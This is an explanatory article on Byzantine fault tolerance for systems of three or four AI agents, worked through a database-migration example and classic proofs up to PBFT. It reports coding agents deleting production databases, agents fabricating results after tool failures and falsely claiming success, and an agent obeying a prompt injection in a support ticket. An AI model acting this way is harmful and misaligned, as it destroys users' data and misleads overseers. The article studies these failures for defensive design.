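# Trusted third parties and Byzantine fault tolerance in systems of three AI agents

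## What does it mean for a few AI agents to agree when one may be faulty?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to keep acting as one while some of them send false or contradictory messages. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan, although they can communicate only by messenger and some of them may be traitors. The generals stood for processors in systems that must not fail, such as missile defence. The same problem now arises for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a query, editing a file or calling another service, and an ordinary program called the agent harness carries them out and sends the model's messages. Under the usual assumptions, a group needs at least four members to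 tolerate one that lies, so a group of three cannot tolerate any. A common workaround is to appoint a trusted third party, usually a person, to settle what the agents cannot.

### Three agents and one database

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, administer a company's database, and a new layout for the data is ready. Each agent must either "migrate", writing all further records in the new layout, or "hold", staying with the old one. Either choice works if all three make it. If A and B migrate while C holds, C keeps writing old-style records into tables that the other two have rearranged, which corrupts the database. An agent writes nothing until it has decided. A person, H, is on call and can answer questions.

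AI agents can already destroy live data. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, reported that a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and its backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to its cloud provider. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted data from a customer's production database, and Fortune (2025) quoted Replit's chief executive calling the deletion "unacceptable". A single agent did the damage in both cases. Requiring several agents to agree before any irreversible action could help prevent this, but the safeguard depends on how well they can reach agreement when one of them is faulty.

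### How an agent can fail

A node is one participant in a protocol. Agents A, B and C are each one node, which includes both the model and its harness. A node is honest until it departs from the protocol, after which it is faulty. By convention, n is the number of nodes and f is the maximum number of faulty nodes the system is designed to tolerate.

The mildest fault is a crash fault, in which a node stops but sends no false messages. Suppose the service that hosts A's model stops responding. A's harness waits, times out and sends no vote. B and C are now one vote short, but nothing they have received from A is false. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) places omission faults one level above crash faults in severity. In an omission fault, the node keeps running but loses some of the messages it should send or receive.

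A Byzantine fault has no such limits. The node may do anything, including lying and telling different nodes different things, and it need not intend any harm. Suppose C checks the backup, receives only half of the output, and tells A and B that the backup is complete. Agents make this kind of false report quite often. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs on real files and databases, then graded the final answers against the truth. Depending on the model, 6–26% of the runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Fabrication was most common when results were truncated, at 38% of those runs. In one, the agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure was 48,750. The rate was only 6% for a locked database and about 15% for timeouts. An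 agent can thus send its peers a false report when its tool has merely stopped, so a designer cannot assume that the other agents will see a tool's crash as a crash.

The peers also can't count on noticing a false report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined public records of customer-service agents and found that in 616 of 1,730 failed tasks, the agent closed by claiming to have done the job. Advani then had five language models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge a sample of the transcripts. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because they took confident closing language as evidence of success. In the Replit incident, according to SFist (2025), the customer, Jason Lemkin, said the agent fabricated reports and told him recovery was impossible. Vanlightly adds that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and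 got the data back.

Equivocation, the Byzantine behaviour that causes most of the trouble in what follows, means sending different nodes conflicting statements about the same matter. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a support ticket (prompt injection), and C reads the ticket and obeys them, telling A "I will migrate" and B "I will hold". Each message looks ordinary to the agent that receives it. Lamport and colleagues remarked that designers often overlook this type of failure, and some experiments on AI agents still leave it out. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), for example, required its adversarial agents to send the same message to everyone. An agent could also equivocate by accident. If C's harness queries the model separately for A and B, and the model's output varies between calls, A and B may get different answers. A harness that composes one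 message and copies it to both avoids this accident, but does not protect against an attacker who controls the harness.

### What counts as agreement

Consensus is a procedure by which all honest nodes decide on the same permitted value. Each node starts with its own value, here "migrate" or "hold", exchanges messages with the others, and eventually makes a decision it cannot take back. The procedure must meet three requirements.

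- *Agreement*: no two honest nodes decide differently.
- *Validity*: if all honest nodes start with the same value, they may decide only that value.
- *Termination*: every honest node eventually decides.

Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to get without the third. Agents that always hold satisfy agreement and termination, but they violate validity because they hold even when all three started with "migrate". Agents that each follow their own opinion satisfy validity and termination, but the first time their opinions differ, they violate agreement and corrupt the database. Agents that never decide don't violate agreement or validity, but they accomplish nothing. If A starts with "migrate" and B with "hold", validity permits either outcome, as long as both adopt the same one. Dwork and colleagues, who call the validity requirement unanimity, also consider a weaker version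 that applies only when no node is faulty.

Engineers usually divide these requirements into safety and liveness. Safety means that honest nodes never decide differently, though many authors, including Dwork and colleagues, also count validity as part of it. Liveness means that honest nodes eventually decide. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment, and in the example no later message can repair it, because A has migrated, C has held, and the records are already mixed. If the agents lose liveness instead, they remain undecided and write nothing, so the company suffers an outage but keeps its data. For a database, most operators would presumably give up liveness first. Language-model agents also tend to lose liveness first, since the groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested failed mostly by running out of time and seldom by settling on a corrupted value.

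The definition of consensus does not require the agreed value to be right. Suppose A, B and C all consult the same status page, which wrongly shows a finished backup, and all three start with "migrate". They exchange votes, decide "migrate" and lose data, even though they have met every requirement of consensus. Lamport and colleagues wrote that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution can guarantee only that every processor uses the same one. For an important input, they proposed having several separate devices provide it.

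Proposals to apply Byzantine fault tolerance to AI sometimes blur the distinction between agreement and correctness. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) imagine a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The majority prevails and the car drives on. In the example, the object is a bag. Had it been a person, the same votes would have produced the same decision, and the consensus procedure would still have worked as designed. Their assurance of a correct outcome holds only if every mistaken module counts as faulty and such modules are few. For this reason, they recommend building the modules differently from one another, so that a single flaw is less likely to mislead them all.

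### Signatures and deadlines

The number of faulty nodes a group can tolerate depends heavily on whether messages carry signatures that other nodes can verify and whether there is a known limit on how long messages take to arrive.

A digital signature is a code that a node attaches to a message using a secret key. Nobody without that key can produce the code, but anyone can use the matching public key to check it and detect any change to the message. Without signatures, A may know that a message came from C but cannot prove to B what C wrote. With them, A can forward C's signed "migrate" to B, who holds C's signed "hold", and both can see that C has equivocated. Lamport and colleagues assumed only that nobody can forge an honest node's signature; traitors may share their keys and sign for each other. A signature is evidence of who sent a statement, not of whether it is true. If C sincerely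 but wrongly reports that a backup exists, its harness will still sign the report.

Synchrony is the assumption that every message arrives within a known time limit. (The formal version also puts a known limit on how much faster one node can run than another.) If the limit is one minute and C's vote has not arrived after one minute, A can conclude that C is faulty and proceed. The limit is hard to choose for language models because they may take seconds over one question and many minutes over another, and their providers may slow or queue requests at busy times. If the designer sets the limit too low, honest nodes count as faulty, and Dwork and colleagues point out that this could soon happen to all of them. Castro and Liskov (1999) warned in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that when a system relies on synchrony for correctness, an attacker can get the other nodes to exclude an honest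 node just by delaying it, which is generally easier than taking it over.

Partial synchrony is the weaker assumption that messages eventually become timely, though nobody knows in advance when. Dwork and colleagues introduced it as a middle course, because without any time limit no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if even one node may crash. In one version, a limit on delivery time exists but the designer does not know it. In the other, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown point, called the global stabilization time. Before then, messages may be late or lost through no fault of the nodes. A protocol for this setting must preserve safety however badly the network performs, and must provide liveness once the network settles down. In the example, an hour of congestion at the model provider may keep A, B and C undecided for an hour, but it must never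 cause A to migrate while B holds. The paper received the Dijkstra Prize at the distributed-computing conference DISC, which credited the idea with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems (DISC, 2007). PBFT, the protocol of Castro and Liskov, similarly does not depend on timing for safety, and its liveness requires only that delays do not grow indefinitely.

### How many nodes a group needs

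A group needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to survive f Byzantine faults. The journal article *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* expresses the same limit in terms of group size, with n nodes surviving at most ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋ faulty ones, where the brackets mean rounding down. Three nodes can't survive any faults, because 2/3 rounds down to zero. Four nodes can survive one fault, and it takes seven to survive two.

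Crash faults require fewer nodes than Byzantine faults. Under partial synchrony, 2f + 1 nodes are enough to tolerate f crashes, so three agents can survive one, because any two majorities overlap. Suppose A, B and C act only on a quorum, meaning a required number of matching votes, of two. If C stops, A and B can still form a quorum. If A and B decide "migrate" while C is merely slow, C cannot later form a quorum for "hold" without one of them, and whichever it asks will truthfully report the earlier decision. Two agents cannot safely tolerate a crash in this way. When A hears nothing from B, it cannot tell whether B has crashed or is slow, so if each must be able to carry on alone, A may migrate while B holds. The argument for three agents assumes that they report earlier decisions truthfully, but a Byzantine node may lie.

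| Nodes (n) | Crash faults survived (n ≥ 2f + 1) | Byzantine faults survived (n ≥ 3f + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |

Both rules depend on assumptions about signatures and time. According to Dwork and colleagues, the Byzantine rule holds under partial synchrony with or without signatures, but under full synchrony, where deadlines are known, it holds only without them. Known deadlines also relax the crash rule, because a group that can recognise a crash for certain can survive any number of them. For language models, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) stresses that the 3f + 1 theorem concerns whether a correct algorithm exists. Four agents that simply talk the matter over are numerous enough to run such an algorithm, but they are not necessarily running one.

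### The person on call

Operators who have three agents and want protection against a liar often use a trusted third party, a participant outside the group that the agents assume will follow the rules. A human oracle is a person in this role whose answer the agents treat as final. If agents A, B and C cannot agree, they ask the human oracle, H. When H answers "hold", every honest agent holds, whatever C may have told the other two. For this to work, H must at least give all three the same answer. The protocol does not make H follow the rules, and the agents have no procedure for detecting that H is careless or that an impostor has taken over H's account.

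The word "oracle" has other meanings in related work. In writing about blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, an oracle is a feed of outside data, such as a price or a weather reading, that programs on the ledger cannot look up themselves. deVadoss and Artzt use the word for an AI model that people consult for advice but don't allow to act. A human oracle reverses those roles, since the agents ask and act while the person decides.

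## Why can one liar defeat three nodes?

A majority vote among three nodes can fail when one of them lies, even though the two honest nodes outnumber the liar. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved this. Until then, engineers generally assumed that such a vote was safe, as Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper. According to Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, the work concerned aircraft computers that had to agree on altimeter readings although one altimeter might fail. Knowledge of the problem spread slowly. A former Boeing employee told Lamport in 1997 that the company's passenger-aircraft designers had known of it since 1986, while its military and space-station teams still did not understand it in the early 1990s.

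A plain vote fails because of equivocation, where a liar tells different peers different things. Suppose A starts with "migrate" and B with "hold", and C tells A "migrate" but tells B "hold". A counts two votes to one for migrating, B counts two to one for holding, and the database is corrupted. A and B can't identify the liar by comparing what C told them, because each must rely on the other's report and neither knows which of its two peers is lying.

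The limit holds even under the favorable conditions that Lamport and colleagues assumed: every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and a node can detect a missing message, which requires a deadline. They called unsigned messages "oral" because the sender controls the whole content and can therefore misreport what another node told it.

### The same evidence for two different liars

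Lamport and colleagues simplified the problem to a single order, which one node, the commander, sends to the others, its lieutenants. All honest lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is honest, that order must be the one the commander sent. Here, A is the commander, and B and C are the lieutenants.

Any consensus protocol for three nodes would also solve this problem. A would send its order to B and C, and all three would then run the protocol, each starting with the order it holds. If A is honest, every honest node starts with A's order, so validity requires them to decide on it. If A lies, agreement still ensures that B and C make the same decision. So if three nodes cannot solve the single-order problem, they cannot reach consensus either.

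Suppose A is honest and orders both lieutenants to migrate, but C lies and tells B, "A told me hold." B must migrate, because an honest commander ordered it. Now suppose A is the liar and sends "migrate" to B and "hold" to C. C truthfully tells B, "A told me hold." B receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell whether A or C is lying and must migrate both times. B must therefore migrate whenever A tells it to, whatever C reports.

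The same reasoning applies to C, which must hold whenever A tells it to, even if B reports that A said "migrate". When A sends the two contradictory orders, B migrates and C holds.

Lamport and colleagues warned readers not to trust this argument. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of mathematics or computer science where informal reasoning was more likely to mislead. Its weak point is the assumption that a liar can always keep its story consistent. If a protocol had B and C question each other for many rounds, a liar inventing a long history could contradict itself.

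The 1980 paper had already closed this gap. Pease and colleagues constructed a liar that tells each honest node exactly what that node would have heard if the other honest node were the liar. Because each message depends on earlier ones, they defined the lies step by step and showed that the deception works for any number of rounds, even infinitely many.

### Six copies of one program

*Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a simpler proof that doesn't require knowing what the program does. The version below, with one commander, follows *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021).

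Suppose somebody offers a program that solves the commander's problem for three nodes, one of which may lie. Install it on six machines, two for each role, and call them A, B, C, A′, B′ and C′. Give A the order "migrate" and A′ the order "hold". Then, instead of wiring the machines as two separate groups of three, wire them in a ring, or hexagon:

A – B – C′ – A′ – B′ – C – (back to A)

Every machine has two neighbours in the roles that its program expects. B, for instance, is linked to a commander and to a machine in the role of C, and cannot detect that this machine is C′, which receives its orders from A′. The program's designer guaranteed nothing about such a ring, so the six machines might behave absurdly or run forever. But an experimenter can still switch them on, and each will then do something definite.

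Any two neighbouring machines in the ring, say A and B, can be treated as the honest nodes in an ordinary group of three. The other four machines form a chain that touches this pair only at its ends. One liar, C, can run all four programs on its own computer, passing messages among them internally and letting the end machines, C′ and C, write to B and A respectively. A and B then receive exactly the messages they would receive in the ring, so they behave the same way. The program's guarantees apply to them because this is a three-node run with one liar.

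Three such runs are enough for the proof.

| Liar | Honest nodes | Machines the liar simulates | What the program must ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A (ordered "migrate") and B | C′, A′, B′, C | B migrates |
| B | A′ (ordered "hold") and C′ | B′, C, A, B | C′ holds |
| A | B and C′ | A′, B′, C, A | B and C′ decide alike |

The honest nodes behave in each run as they do in the ring, so all three requirements apply to the ring at once. B must migrate, C′ must hold, and the two must make the same decision. No program can meet all three requirements, so the proposed program must fail in at least one of the three runs.

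The attacker needs only copies of the program, not knowledge of its weaknesses. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤ 1/3 Error is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2021), a post on a research blog, describes this as the adversary using the protocol against itself. The post also extends the result to crusader agreement, a weaker goal that lets honest nodes report that they found no valid order, as long as no two of them adopt different orders. Three nodes are therefore still too few even if B and C can abstain when their evidence conflicts. B must still migrate when C lies, in case A is honest, and C must still hold when B lies.

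### Programs that flip coins

The proof above assumes that a program always responds to the same messages in the same way. Language models often do not, and a designer might also add randomness so that a liar cannot predict what the honest nodes will do. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (Graham and Yao, 1989) shows that with three nodes and one liar, even a randomized protocol cannot guarantee success with a probability above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. This limit applies when the liar can read the honest nodes' messages in each round before sending its own. If the liar must send at the same time as the honest nodes, the best guarantee rises to two thirds, a result the paper credits to earlier work by Karlin and Yao.

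Graham and Yao also gave a protocol that achieves the 61.8%. A sends its order to B and C. B keeps the order with probability 0.618 and otherwise switches to the opposite order, then tells C its choice. If B's choice matches the order C received from A, C follows it. If not, C keeps A's order with probability 0.618 and otherwise switches. When A sends "migrate" to B and "hold" to C, B and C disagree only if both keep their orders, which has probability 0.618 × 0.618, or about 38.2%.

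The protocol is useless for a production database. Even when all three agents are honest, B switches away from A's order 38.2% of the time, so the protocol fails as often with no liar as it does with the worst possible liar.

### How a fourth node breaks the tie

With three nodes, a lieutenant's only evidence is the commander's order and the other lieutenant's report of it. If they conflict, the lieutenant has no basis for choosing between them. A fourth node, D, supplies a third piece of evidence. The oral-message algorithm of Lamport and colleagues uses it as follows when n = 4 and f = 1.

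1. A sends its order to B, C and D.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what it received from A.
3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of its three values: the one it received from A and the two that the other lieutenants reported.

If an expected message does not arrive, the lieutenant counts it as a default value, here "hold".

Suppose lieutenant D lies. A orders "migrate", but D tells B and C that A said "hold". B and C each receive "migrate" from A, "migrate" from each other and "hold" from D, so both migrate. D could also tell B and C different things or stay silent, but it controls only one of the three values each of them receives, so it cannot change the majority.

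There is at most one liar, so if the commander lies, all three lieutenants are honest. Suppose A sends "migrate" to B, "hold" to C and "migrate" to D. Each lieutenant truthfully reports the order it received, so all three count two votes for "migrate" and one for "hold", and all migrate. If A had sent "hold" to two of them, all three would have held. A can influence which order wins but cannot make the lieutenants act differently from one another, because they all count the same three values.

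The four agents can use this to reach consensus by taking turns as commander, each sending its own starting value. Every honest agent then has the same list of four values and can apply the same rule, such as following the majority and holding if there is a tie. If all the honest agents started with "migrate", at least three of the four values are "migrate", so under majority rule they choose it, as validity requires.

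Each order takes nine messages, three from the commander and six between the lieutenants, so the full exchange takes 36. It needs two rounds of communication. Fischer and Lynch later proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement against f liars in fewer than f + 1 rounds, as Lynch recounts. The requirements grow quickly with the number of liars. To tolerate two, the same algorithm needs seven nodes, three rounds and 156 messages per order. Later algorithms need far fewer messages for large groups.

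The fourth node also needs direct links to the others. Fischer and colleagues proved that to survive f liars, a network must stay connected after the removal of any 2f nodes. With four agents and one liar, every pair must therefore communicate directly. If B and D can reach each other only through A and C, a lying A can alter the messages it relays, and D cannot tell whether A's version or C's is true. Many agent systems route all messages through one coordinating agent. Under these assumptions, such a system cannot survive a lying coordinator, however many agents it has.

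### Why larger groups face the same limit

Three nodes cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may lie, so neither can any larger group in which a third or more of the nodes may lie. Lamport and colleagues proved this by having each of three nodes simulate part of the larger group.

If a program let six nodes survive two liars, three machines could run it by simulating two nodes each. A lying machine would corrupt only the two nodes it simulates. The other four would still agree, because the program tolerates two liars, and each honest machine would adopt the decision of its nodes. Three machines would then survive one liar, which is impossible, so no such program can exist for six nodes.

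The argument works for any group of 3 to 3f nodes, since it can be divided into three parts of at most f nodes each. With 3f + 1 nodes, at least one part must contain f + 1 or more. A single lying machine could then corrupt more nodes than the program was built to survive, so the argument no longer applies.

An operator can create the same problem by accident. Nine agents should tolerate two liars, but if they run on three servers with three agents each, an attacker who takes over one server controls three agents. Against such attacks, the system is equivalent to one with three nodes.

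### Why an approximate answer is no easier

The limit holds even if the nodes need only approximate agreement. Suppose A, as commander, sends B and C a time for some operation. Honest lieutenants must end up with times within ten minutes of each other and, if A is honest, within ten minutes of the time it sent. Lamport and colleagues showed that three nodes cannot do this either, because any procedure that did could be converted into one for exact agreement.

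For the conversion, A sends 1:00 to mean "migrate" and 2:00 to mean "hold". B and C run the supposed procedure and each obtain a time. A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier migrates, and one whose time is 1:50 or later holds. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other for its decision and copies it, or holds if the other is also undecided.

If A is honest, an honest lieutenant's time is within ten minutes of 1:00 or 2:00, so it obeys the order without asking. If A lies, both lieutenants are honest and their times differ by at most ten minutes, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later. Either they reach the same decision directly, or at least one asks and gets a truthful answer. This meets both requirements for exact agreement, which is impossible for three nodes when one is a liar. The same argument works for a wider tolerance if A sends times further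 apart.

### The step that signatures block

All these results depend on the liar being able to invent what other nodes said. Pease and colleagues pointed out that the limit disappears if a faulty node can lie about its own value and withhold messages but cannot alter what it passes on. Digital signatures impose this restriction if every agent knows the others' public keys before the protocol starts. Without this trusted setup, the limit still applies, according to Decentralized Thoughts, because a liar could make up keys for the nodes it simulates.

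Roughgarden shows exactly where the hexagon proof fails if the program signs every message. In the run where A lies, A has to simulate four machines: A, A′, B′ and C. It can simulate A and A′ because it has A's secret key and can sign as many contradictory orders as it likes. But it lacks the keys of B and C, which B′ and C must use to sign their messages. Without those signed messages, A cannot reproduce everything that B and C′ would receive in the ring. The honest nodes may then behave differently from their counterparts in the ring, so the three requirements no longer all have to hold there.

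The same obstacle stops the simpler lie that C told B. To support the claim "A told me hold", C must now show B a "hold" message signed by A. If A is honest and ordered "migrate", it never signed "hold", and C cannot forge its signature.

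## Why does practical Byzantine fault tolerance need a fourth node?

Signatures let honest nodes expose a liar that contradicts itself, but only if they can compare its statements before they decide. They cannot be sure of doing so when nobody knows how long a message may take. This is why tolerating f liars under partial synchrony takes at least 3f + 1 nodes even with signatures, as Dwork and colleagues proved in 1988. PBFT works in this setting, so it needs four nodes to tolerate one liar.

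### A liar between two nodes that cannot hear each other

Suppose a protocol lets A, B and C tolerate one lying agent. If C crashes at the start while A and B both begin with "migrate", A and B must eventually migrate without C, say after ten minutes. If A crashes instead, while B and C both begin with "hold", B and C must eventually hold, say after twelve minutes.

Now suppose that no agent crashes, but B is dishonest. A starts with "migrate" and C starts with "hold". Messages to and from B arrive immediately, while congestion delays all messages between A and C for an hour. B runs two copies of the honest program. One copy starts with "migrate" and talks only to A, and the other starts with "hold" and talks only to C. A receives exactly what it would have received if C had crashed, so it migrates after ten minutes. C receives exactly what it would have received if A had crashed, so it holds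 after twelve minutes.

B forged nothing, because each copy of its program receives messages from only one other node and needs only B's own signatures and those that this node really supplied. In the hexagon proof, the liar had to imitate other nodes, which signatures prevent. Once the congestion clears, A and C can compare B's signed messages and prove that it lied, but by then they have already acted.

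Waiting longer would not have helped. If A waits two hours for C, the delay may last three, and if A waits until C replies, it will never decide when C has crashed. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the argument holds even if all nodes received each other's public keys in advance and the attacker must choose which node to corrupt before the protocol starts. But the attack requires both delayed messages and a lying node, so it fails if every signed message arrives by a known deadline.

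The attack works even if only one link lacks a known delay limit. *Granular Synchrony* (Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues, 2024) establishes exactly when consensus with signatures is possible in networks where some links have a known limit and others do not. With three nodes, one of which may lie, all three links must have a known limit. If the link between A and C lacks one, an attacker who controls B can make A and C reach different decisions.

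### Where 3f + 1 comes from

Counting votes leads to the same limit. A node can wait for at most n − f votes before it acts, because f nodes may be faulty and never answer. Any two quorums of n − f nodes have at least (n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f members in common. An honest node in this overlap prevents conflicting decisions, since it will not vote for both "migrate" and "hold". A liar will vote for both, and up to f members of the overlap may be liars. The overlap must therefore be larger than f:

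n − 2f > f, so n > 3f, which means n ≥ 3f + 1.

The calculation allows for f silent nodes as well as f lying ones, even though only f nodes are assumed to be faulty. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* explains that the f nodes that did not answer may be honest but slow, in which case all f faulty nodes may be among those that did. For crash faults, an overlap of one node is enough, so only 2f + 1 nodes are needed.

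| Nodes | Quorum | Smallest overlap | If one node lies | If one node is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Unsafe: the overlap may be the liar | The other two can proceed |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Safe: the overlap includes two honest nodes | Everything halts |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Safe: the overlap includes an honest node | The other three can proceed |

With three nodes and a quorum of two, C can vote "migrate" with A and "hold" with B. Each decision then has a quorum, and the two quorums share only C.

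A quorum of three requires all three agents to agree. This is safe because no agent can migrate without a vote from every honest agent, and an honest agent that voted to migrate will not also vote to hold. But any agent can block a decision just by crashing, and the other two cannot safely decide without it. Suppose A and C have voted to migrate and hear nothing from B. B may have crashed, or it may have received both their votes, added its own and migrated before losing its connection. If A and C now switch to holding, they may corrupt the database.

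A fifth agent would not help, because five nodes still tolerate only one faulty node. Castro and Liskov point out that nodes beyond 3f + 1, where f is the number of faulty nodes tolerated, slow the protocol without making it more resilient.

### One request in a group of four

PBFT keeps several copies of a service identical by having every node carry out the same requests in the same order, a technique called state machine replication. The requests come from clients, which are programs outside the group. Each request gets a number that sets its place in the order, and the nodes have to agree on that number. Castro and Liskov called their protocol practical because it was fast enough for ordinary use. A file system they built on it ran only 3% slower than a standard one without replication.

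Suppose a release program sends agents A, B, C and D a signed request to migrate, while a monitoring program sends them a signed request to hold. The agents will follow whichever request gets the next free number, 7. A is the current leader, or "primary", and proposes the numbers. With at most one faulty node, the protocol runs as follows.

1. *Pre-prepare.* A assigns number 7 to "migrate" and sends the others a signed proposal. It contains the number and a digest, a short code computed from the text of the request. An honest node accepts only one request for number 7 from the same leader.
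2. *Prepare.* B, C and D each tell all the others that they accept the proposal. A node is "prepared" when it has A's proposal and two matching prepare messages from different nodes other than A. (Its own message counts.) Three of the four nodes have then backed "migrate".
3. *Commit.* Each prepared node tells all the others that it is prepared. When a node has three matching commit messages, including its own, it carries out the request, after finishing any with lower numbers.
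4. *Reply.* Each node sends the result to the client, which accepts it after two identical replies, because at most one can come from a liar.

If all four agents are honest, they exchange 24 messages among themselves: three proposals, nine prepare messages and twelve commit messages. The client waits through five message delays, including its own request and the reply.

PBFT grew out of Viewstamped Replication, a protocol that tolerates only crashes. In Viewstamped Replication, the leader announces a number for each request, waits until f other nodes have recorded it, and then acts on the request. The other nodes can trust the announcement because a leader that can only crash will not announce two different requests under one number. A PBFT leader might, so the nodes check with one another before relying on its proposal. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov,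 2010) describes the principle as trusting the group but not the individuals.

The prepare step ensures that at most one request becomes prepared under number 7 while A leads. Two different requests would each need the backing of three nodes, so at least one honest node would have to back both, which the protocol forbids.

The commit step is needed because a prepared node has evidence that a quorum backed the request, but not that any other node has the same evidence. Harvard's *PBFT*, a set of course notes, shows why this matters with seven nodes, two of them faulty, and a quorum of five. In the database example, a faulty leader proposes "migrate" to two honest nodes and "hold" to two others. The fifth honest node receives "migrate" votes from the first two and from both faulty nodes, which makes five with its own, but its outgoing messages are not getting through. The other four honest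 nodes cannot tell this from a crash. They are evenly split, so with the second faulty node's vote they may settle on "hold". If nodes acted on five votes without a commit step, the isolated node would already have migrated.

Requiring a second round of five votes prevents this. At least three of the five nodes that report being prepared are honest, and any later quorum of five must include at least one of them. The example needs more than four nodes because in a group of four, proof that the leader lied would also prove that the other three are honest, so they could safely wait for one another. PBFT still uses the same steps for every group size.

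### What a new leader must preserve

If A crashes or obstructs the others, they replace it. Each node starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the node carries out the request, the node stops accepting A's proposals and calls for the next leader in a fixed rotation. A timer that is too short causes needless changes of leader, but never conflicting decisions. The nodes double the waiting time after each failed attempt, so it eventually exceeds the real delays. A single liar cannot force a change, and because the leadership rotates, at most f leaders in a row can be faulty.

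Any request that an honest node may already have carried out must keep its number under the new leader. Suppose A lies, proposing "migrate" to B and C but "hold" to D. B and C become prepared and send their commit messages. A sends a commit message only to C. C now has three commit messages, counting its own, so it migrates. Then C loses its connection. B becomes the new leader and has messages from A and D as well as its own. A and D both favour "hold". If B followed the majority, B and D would hold although C has already migrated.

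Liskov points out that this is why a new leader cannot rely on majority opinion. As many as 2f nodes may vouch for the wrong request, made up of f lying nodes and f honest nodes that they have misled. PBFT instead has each node send the new leader a certificate for every request it has prepared, containing the signed proposal and the matching prepare messages. B has a certificate for "migrate", signed by A, B and C. No node can have one for "hold", because only A and D backed it. B must therefore propose "migrate" as number 7 again.

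The commit step guarantees that the new leader will see such a certificate. C could act only after three nodes had reported being prepared. At least two of those three were honest, and any three nodes that report to the new leader include at least one of those two. If certificates from different periods of leadership conflict, the new leader uses the most recent one. It must also pass on the reports it received, so that the other nodes can repeat its calculation and reject it if it ignored a certificate.

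### The same steps with three nodes

If a three-node system keeps the requirement of three votes, one silent node stops the protocol. Lowering the requirement to two lets a lying leader get the other two nodes to accept different values. In the table, A is the leader.

| Step | Three votes required, B silent | Two votes required, A lying |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-prepare | A proposes "migrate" to C | A proposes "migrate" to B and "hold" to C |
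| Prepare | Only A and C back "migrate", so neither becomes prepared | A and B back "migrate"; A and C back "hold" |
| Commit | Nobody can commit | A sends each of them a matching commit message, so B migrates and C holds |
| Reply | The client receives no result | Each client receives two matching replies and accepts them |
| Change of leader | Impossible, since it also takes three nodes | Too late |

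With three votes required, the agents are worse off than under a protocol designed only for crashes.

With two votes required, the protocol can fail even under an honest leader. Suppose A leads honestly, B is the liar, and A's messages to C are late. A and B exchange the necessary votes for "migrate", and A migrates. Then A loses its connection and B becomes leader. B needs only its own report and C's. C doesn't know about "migrate", and B leaves its own certificate out of its report. B then proposes "hold", and C has no reason to refuse. B can't forge evidence if messages are signed, but it can still withhold it. In a group of four, A could not have migrated until another honest node also had the certificate. A trusted component in each node can lower the number of nodes required from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1, but ordinary signatures cannot.

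Restarting the nodes regularly doesn't remove the need for a fourth one either. Castro and Liskov's later version of PBFT restores each node to a clean state at intervals, so the limit of f faults applies only within a short period, which may be a few minutes. A group of four can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as no two occur in the same period, but a group of three still can't tolerate even one.

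### Why agents should vote on a recorded action

The agents' votes determine the order of requests, but not the results of carrying them out. PBFT requires every node to start in the same state and to be deterministic, so that the same request in the same state always produces the same result. Otherwise, honest nodes can follow the same sequence of requests and end up in different states.

Ordinary software sometimes breaks this rule. A file system records when each file last changed, so if every node reads its own clock, the copies will differ. In Castro and Liskov's design, the leader chooses the time and attaches it to the request, so the nodes vote on both together. The other nodes check by a fixed rule that the value is acceptable. If the leader should not choose alone, it first collects proposals from 2f + 1 nodes, and every node computes the same result from them, such as the median.

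Language models break the rule far more seriously. Suppose the agreed request is "write and run a script that migrates the customer table". Each agent uses its model to write a script, and one script renames a column that another deletes. The agents' results now differ, even though no agent has lied. The client may never receive two identical replies, and when the agents compare digests of their data, as PBFT nodes regularly do, honest agents look faulty.

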